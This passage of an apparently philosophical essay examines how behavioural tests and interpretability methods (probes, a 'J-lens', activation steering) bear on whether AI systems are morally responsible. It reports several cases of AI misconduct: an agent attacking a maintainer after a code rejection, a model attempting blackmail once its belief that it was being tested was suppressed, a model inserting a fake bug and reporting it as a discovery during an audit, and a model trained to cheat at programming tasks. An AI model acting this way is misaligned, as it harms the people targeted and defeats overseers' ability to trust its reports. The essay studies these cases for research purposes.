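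Researchers also disagree about how well models notice moral reasons. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests point out the morally relevant facts in advance, and so may greatly overestimate models' ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When frontier models listed what a good analysis of a case should cover, they included 83–89% of the considerations on human-written lists. Both could be right, because finding considerations when asked for a moral analysis is easier than noticing one among many emails while doing another job. The letting-agency test should therefore place the note about the brother among dozens of notes about keys and deposits.

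### Which criteria behaviour bears on

Behaviour can be evidence that a system meets criteria defined by what it would do. If a model kept a large gap in unfamiliar situations, across many paraphrases and under serious pressure, this would be strong evidence that it has the receptivity and reactivity to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, and a commitment in Fleig-Goldstein's sense. Schlick's criterion is easier to test because it requires only that reward and punishment usefully influence the system's later behaviour.

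Behaviour can also count against a system. Swings of 99 points between paraphrases are evidence that a model does not recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, at least on that task. If such swings appeared in most of what it did, it would also fail Wallace's condition for fair blame. A single failure is much weaker evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model may fail a test because of the test's format, yet still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to different answers. Such a failure is closer to an excuse than an exemption, because the system has the capacity but something blocked it on one occasion. Somebody also has to choose how many such failures would justify an exemption.

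For some criteria, no result of a matched test would matter, and philosophers designed several of their examples that way. By definition, a moral zombie protects the sister as often as a person would. Beth has the same values as Ann after the brainwashing, so Hakli and Mäkelä could not tell from her responses to reasons whether those values are her own. Kant held that freedom cannot be observed, and Fenoglio says that standing does not depend on behaviour. People who hold these views could accept every number in the letting-agency table and still deny that the model was responsible.

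Whether behaviour can show concern for other people depends partly on what concern means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that includes motivation and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. If a model interrupted its own work to warn the sister without being told to, that would give some evidence of concern as Semler understands it, especially if the model tried again after getting no reply, but Véliz would still want to know whether it felt anything.

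## What a system's internal workings can show

A model that interrupts its work to warn the sister may have registered that she is in danger, or it may have learned in training to add a warning whenever someone asks for a home address. Tests of its behaviour can separate these explanations only if somebody thinks of a situation in which they predict different things. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability can also examine the computation that produced the warning. They have far better access to a language model than neurologists have to a brain, because they can record every number in the computation, change some of them, and run the model again on the same email.

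### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer takes in the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores that determine the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with every text, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same afterward.

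A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Many researchers think that models represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers, which may be strong, weak or absent. With only two numbers, the activations might be h = (3, 1) and the direction for "danger" might be v = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the concept is then

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

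To suppress the concept, a researcher subtracts 2.6 times v, which gives (1.44, −1.08). This reduces the strength of "danger" to zero and leaves anything at right angles to v unchanged. To induce the concept in a text where it is absent, she adds a multiple of v.

She can find v by training a probe, a simple program that reads a property from activations. She runs the model on a thousand emails that describe a danger and a thousand that do not. Training the probe finds the direction that best separates the activations for the two sets. If the probe then sorts new emails correctly, the activations contain information about danger, but this does not show that the information affects what the model writes.

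An experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the difference matters. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It does so by averaging the effect of small changes in a layer's activations on the activations of the final layer:

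J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The lens averages over positions in a thousand texts, so it picks out directions that promote a word in general and not just in one context. Researchers can use the lens to list the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, and to swap one word's direction for another's.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that did not name its language, then replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read the request that followed. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked to name a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The lens found the word "Spanish" about equally often in every task, though only some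 of the answers depended on the information in that form.

Suppose a letting agency's model sends a man his sister's address, and a probe finds that the model's activations represented the danger to her. The part of the computation that wrote the reply may still not have used this information, so the probe result alone can't show that the model knew of the danger and did not care. If the information went unused, the model would resemble a clerk who had a warning in his filing cabinet but hadn't read it. People judge him differently from a clerk who read the warning and sent the address anyway.

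### Testing List's two counterfactuals

Interventions can test both of the counterfactuals by which List defines control: no act without the mental state, and the same act with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a goal of discrediting Shambaugh controlled MJ Rathbun's attack, and that all the necessary files and web pages survive. The test could go as follows:

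1. Run the agent 100 times from the moment of the rejection, and count how often it attacks.
2. Compare activations from runs in which the agent plans to discredit someone with activations from runs in which it plans something else using the same tools. The average difference is a candidate for the goal.
3. Suppress this direction, run the original dispute again, and count the attacks.
4. Find similar disputes in which the agent rarely attacks, induce the direction, and count again.
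5. Repeat the last two steps with a random direction of the same strength, since any large disturbance might change what the agent does.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Situation | Change to the activations | Attacks in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original dispute | None | 62 |
| Original dispute | Goal suppressed | 5 |
| Original dispute | Random direction suppressed | 60 |
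| Similar disputes | None | 4 |
| Similar disputes | Goal induced | 55 |
| Similar disputes | Random direction induced | 6 |

These results would support both counterfactuals, but the developer should check other explanations. Suppressing the direction might have left the agent unable to write anything coherent, so the developer should test whether it can still write a decent bug report. The direction might also represent a hostile tone rather than a goal. In that case, an agent without it might still harm Shambaugh politely, perhaps with a calm complaint to his employer. To test this, the developer could close the agent's blog while inducing the direction and see whether the agent looks for another outlet. If it does, it is behaving as though it has a goal. An agent with only a habit of writing angry posts would probably stop.

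List also asks the harder question of whether the goal explains the act better than some finer detail of the machinery does. The direction v is only one pattern that might realise the goal, so the developer should also give the agent the goal by other means, such as a written instruction, and see whether it behaves the same way. If only v has the effect, that pattern, rather than the goal, seems to explain the act. Somebody also has to decide whether 55 attacks in 100 runs are enough to say that the agent "would" attack, and which disputes count as similar.

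Nobody outside the companies that made MJ Rathbun's models could run this test on it. Companies that keep their models closed do not generally let outsiders record activations. MJ Rathbun's operator also said it switched between several companies' models, and a direction found in one model has no meaning in another.

Published experiments have done something similar on a smaller scale. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that the outcome of its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and had it choose between A and B. In the happy version, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A again. In the sad version, it showed words such as "switch", and the model chose B. When the researchers swapped the "repeat" and "switch" plans, the model's choice reversed in both versions. This is good evidence that the plan caused the choice, although the choice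 was only a single letter.

Such swaps often fail. The researchers also used 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

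Another of their experiments concerned moral considerations directly. They took ten thousand tasks that Haiku 4.5 had partly completed and interrupted each with a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. An earlier copy of the model wrote good answers with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. They trained the model only on these answers, not on its conduct in the tasks. The training nevertheless improved the model's behavior when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-lens while it worked. Suppressing these representations undid most of the improvement.

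List's first counterfactual requires this kind of result, because the better conduct largely disappeared without the moral representation. The result also gives some support to the claim that such a model can respond to moral reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä could accept all of this and point out that the developers had put the representations there.

### Evidence of belief

List's account also requires an agent to have states such as beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom he quotes, consider it a "very live possibility" that language models have them. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and an accurate picture of the world may help it do so. This argument shows that beliefs would be useful to a model, but not that training has produced any. Levinstein and Herrmann call the question of whether models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter".

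Philosophers have criticised some of the evidence that AI systems have beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early researchers trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and that one paper claimed in its title that a model's internal state "knows" when it is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did not generalise well to new kinds of statement. They also objected that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions meant to show that the directions they found in the model's activations affected its output. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for a belief-like representation, which they hold can be met to varying degrees.

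So the question is empirical only for people who agree about what a belief does. Someone who thinks beliefs require experience or a body would not count a representation as a belief just because it met all four requirements.

The most striking evidence of a belief-like state comes from a test in which Gurnee and colleagues cast Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut it down that day. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". With these suppressed, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

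The researchers seem to have removed the model's belief that the situation was unreal, and its good conduct seems to have depended partly on that belief. In the large majority of the altered runs, though, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. He suggests a more mundane explanation of the blackmail result, that suppressing "fake" may simply stop the model from writing that the situation is fake, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the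 runs where it did not mention a test (about 52, by the reported rate). The experiment therefore supports the existence of a belief-like state but does not isolate it from the words that express it.

The 13 attempts at blackmail are also poor grounds for blaming the model, because researchers had interfered with it while it was deciding. Buckareff thinks that direct manipulation of this kind can make an action no longer the agent's own. Researchers learn which states control a model's conduct by taking over some of that control, so when an experiment reveals a lot about an action's causes, the model may have an excuse for that action.

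### Reports about internal states

A wrongdoer's account of why she acted is useful only if she has some access to what moved her. Researchers can test a model's access to its own states by creating a state whose content they know and asking the model about it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is first told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half the trials. The researcher then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A model that always claims to detect something will be wrong in the other half of the trials, where nothing is injected. A second language model grades whether the model noticed an injection and whether it named the right concept.

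*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect that a concept has been injected and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 identified an injected representation of text in capital letters. It did so immediately, so it was not inferring the injection from text it had already written. It described the thought as unnaturally intense, but according to the paper, this may be an embellishment suggested by the prompt.

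According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Lederman and Mahowald argue that these experiments show only that a system can notice that something has changed, not that it has direct access to what changed. A woman can likewise be sure that someone has moved the furniture in her living room and still have to guess which piece was moved.

An observation by Gurnee and colleagues illustrates this worry. They injected no concept into the model, but began its answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". Although this looks like a guess, the J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected another concept at that stage, such as lightning, the model usually reported that concept instead. They then disabled about 1% of the attention heads, which carry information from one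 token to another, choosing those that best transmit J-lens directions. This cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

So there is a causal path from the injected state to the report. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the J-lens selects directions by how likely they make the model to say certain words. The researchers can reply that the model did not produce "lightning" elsewhere in its answer, only when reporting the thought. But naming a planted word is much easier than explaining an action. To answer Shambaugh honestly, MJ Rathbun would have had to identify which of its many states led it to attack him, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could do that.

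### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Language models can give false accounts of how they do even simple calculations. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the J-lens research, mention earlier work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. They point out that people also give false explanations. In experiments on choice blindness, participants choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many then explain why they preferred it. We do not conclude that these participants are never responsible for anything, so an inaccurate explanation is not enough to exempt a model from responsibility, though it is a reason to distrust the model's explanations.

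Researchers can compare what a model writes with what the J-lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When the researchers instead committed it to a factual error, or attributed an implausible preference to somebody else, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

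The researchers describe the "BUT" as an internal objection that the model does not voice. They did not show that the objection came from the preference itself, but it was much weaker before the model was trained as an assistant. The finished argument alone would mislead a reader about what the model had preferred. Arguing for a conclusion one might not have chosen is not always a fault, since barristers do it too, but everyone knows that this is their job.

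In another case, during an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word suggesting deception. If the model later claimed to have made an honest mistake, this record would be evidence against that claim. But this is a single case, and the researchers did not suppress "fake" to see whether the model would change its mind.

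A model's written reasoning is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer when the problem is hard. Nanda explains that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. On a difficult task, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the final answer depends on the text. On an easy question, the model may reach its answer first and then add reasons that played no part in it. Deciding whether to send a man his sister's address probably takes few steps, so a model could write a careful moral justification that had nothing to do with its decision.

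A researcher can test this without looking inside the model. She deletes the sentence about the danger to the sister from the model's written reasoning, lets the model continue, and sees whether its decision changes. If the decision stays the same, that sentence was probably not needed, though the model may have worked out the danger again from the original file. Nanda expects the problem to grow, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

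### Several explanations of one mechanism

Even a successful intervention can have more than one explanation. When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it may first identify the country as France and then retrieve Paris. Nanda suggests that it may instead combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city in a single step. Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the computation than replacing the answer, which favours the two-step explanation. Nanda finds this persuasive, and he and two other researchers reproduced the paper's main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But for some of the questions he examined in that model, replacing either concept worked about equally well, so models may not always answer this kind of question in the same way.

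Researchers must also choose how finely to divide a model's activations. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks them down into a list of features whose length is partly up to the researcher. A longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues argue that no single division need be the correct one. Biologists can study an animal as an organism, a system of organs or a collection of cells, and each description can be accurate and useful for different purposes.

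This flexibility could affect a judgment of blame. One team might find a single feature in MJ Rathbun that promotes hostility to maintainers and conclude that malice caused the attack. Another might split it into features for unfair treatment, getting code accepted, and the style of angry blog posts. Both teams could predict the attack equally well, but the second description makes the agent sound more aggrieved than malicious. To choose between the descriptions, we would have to decide what malice is and whether someone who sincerely feels wronged can have it.

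Gurnee and colleagues make the larger claim that J-lens directions act as a global workspace, a shared store of information that many parts of a system can use for reasoning and report. The expert commentators Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations in the model are available in this way, but they are not yet convinced that these representations form a unified stream, in which each can influence the others through shared mechanisms. This matters for responsibility because weighing reasons means bringing them together. If a model's representations of the sister's danger and the manager's threat influenced the reply by separate routes, it would be hard to say that the model had weighed one against the other.

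### When a researcher calls a state an intention

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat in programming tasks. The request, to write a function that checks credit card numbers, was ordinary and offered no incentive to cheat. As the model began its reply, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues call this a representation of deceptive intent.

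That description goes beyond the evidence. The words had already appeared at an earlier stage of training, when the model had learned from documents describing cheating but had not yet practised it. They became more frequent after it learned to cheat, so they may well have contributed to its later behaviour. But they could also have been an association left over from the documents, with no effect on what the model did.

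Researchers often assume a philosophical position when they name a model's internal state. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. On this definition, a researcher who labels a mechanism "deception" has already assumed that the model has intentions. She could avoid the assumption by calling any system deceptive if its outputs predictably mislead people, but then she could establish deception without looking inside the model.

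Researchers also have to distinguish a representation's content from the system's attitude to it. Believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both states are about a burning house. If a probe found a representation of Shambaugh losing his reputation, MJ Rathbun might have been predicting this, imagining it, trying to avoid it or trying to bring it about. To identify an intention, researchers need an account of what intentions do. One plausible account is that intentions persist over time, lead the agent to look for ways to carry them out, and rule out conflicting plans. Experiments could then test whether a state does these things, but they could not show that the account is right. A company that began calling a state an "intention" without such an account would be in much the same position as St Elizabeths Hospital when it relabelled sociopathy.

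Williams and colleagues also show that similar mechanisms can deserve different moral verdicts. They imagine three circuits (groups of components that work together), each of which makes a model withhold information. The first makes the model hide from regulators its ability to write malicious software. The second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third makes it refuse to diagnose chest pain and tell the user to get emergency care. A detector trained to find suppressed information might flag all three, but most people would condemn only the first. They would explain the difference by who had a right to the information and whether withholding it protected anyone.

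### Control, knowledge and intention

Mechanistic evidence is most useful for judging control. If suppressing a goal stops an action and inducing the goal in similar settings causes the action, engineers have good reason to think that the goal controlled the action in List's sense. The same methods could help decide whether MJ Rathbun's soul file belongs to the mechanism that Fischer and Ravizza's test holds fixed. Engineers could check whether the file's line about not standing down changed how the agent weighed reasons or only made its prose more aggressive.

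Internal evidence about knowledge could distinguish cases that look identical from outside. Suppose three models each send the brother the address. The first never represents the danger. The second represents it but does not use it in deciding what to send. In the third, the danger makes refusal more likely, but the manager's threat outweighs it. Only the third seems to have acted against a reason it took into account, so the case for blaming it is stronger, if it can be blamed at all. The second resembles a careless person, and whether carelessness is an excuse depends on what the agent ought to have noticed, which no record of the model's activations could establish.

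Evidence about intention depends most on prior agreement about what an intention is. If everyone accepts that an intention persists, guides the search for means and excludes rival plans, researchers could in principle show that MJ Rathbun intended to discredit Shambaugh. They might instead show that it intended only to get its code accepted and produced the attack as a likely next move in an argument. The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether it acted maliciously or recklessly.

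This evidence helps little with some criteria, including Véliz's requirement of feeling. The explainer *J-Space* concludes that the J-lens results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Butlin and his co-authors think the results should make people modestly more confident that language models are conscious, but remain very uncertain. For Fenoglio, standing depends on an agent's position among people, which its activations do not record. Kant would classify everything the researchers found as part of the system's empirical character.

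People who agree that responsibility depends on a system's capacities must still decide which capacities it requires, and experimental results alone don't settle that. Suppose complete access to MJ Rathbun's internal workings showed that the agent represented its accusations as false, used that information in choosing its words, and tried several ways of damaging Shambaugh. Someone who thinks that knowledge, control and intention are enough for blame could then blame the agent. Another person could accept all the same findings and not blame it, because she thinks that only a being that can suffer, or whose values are its own, deserves blame.
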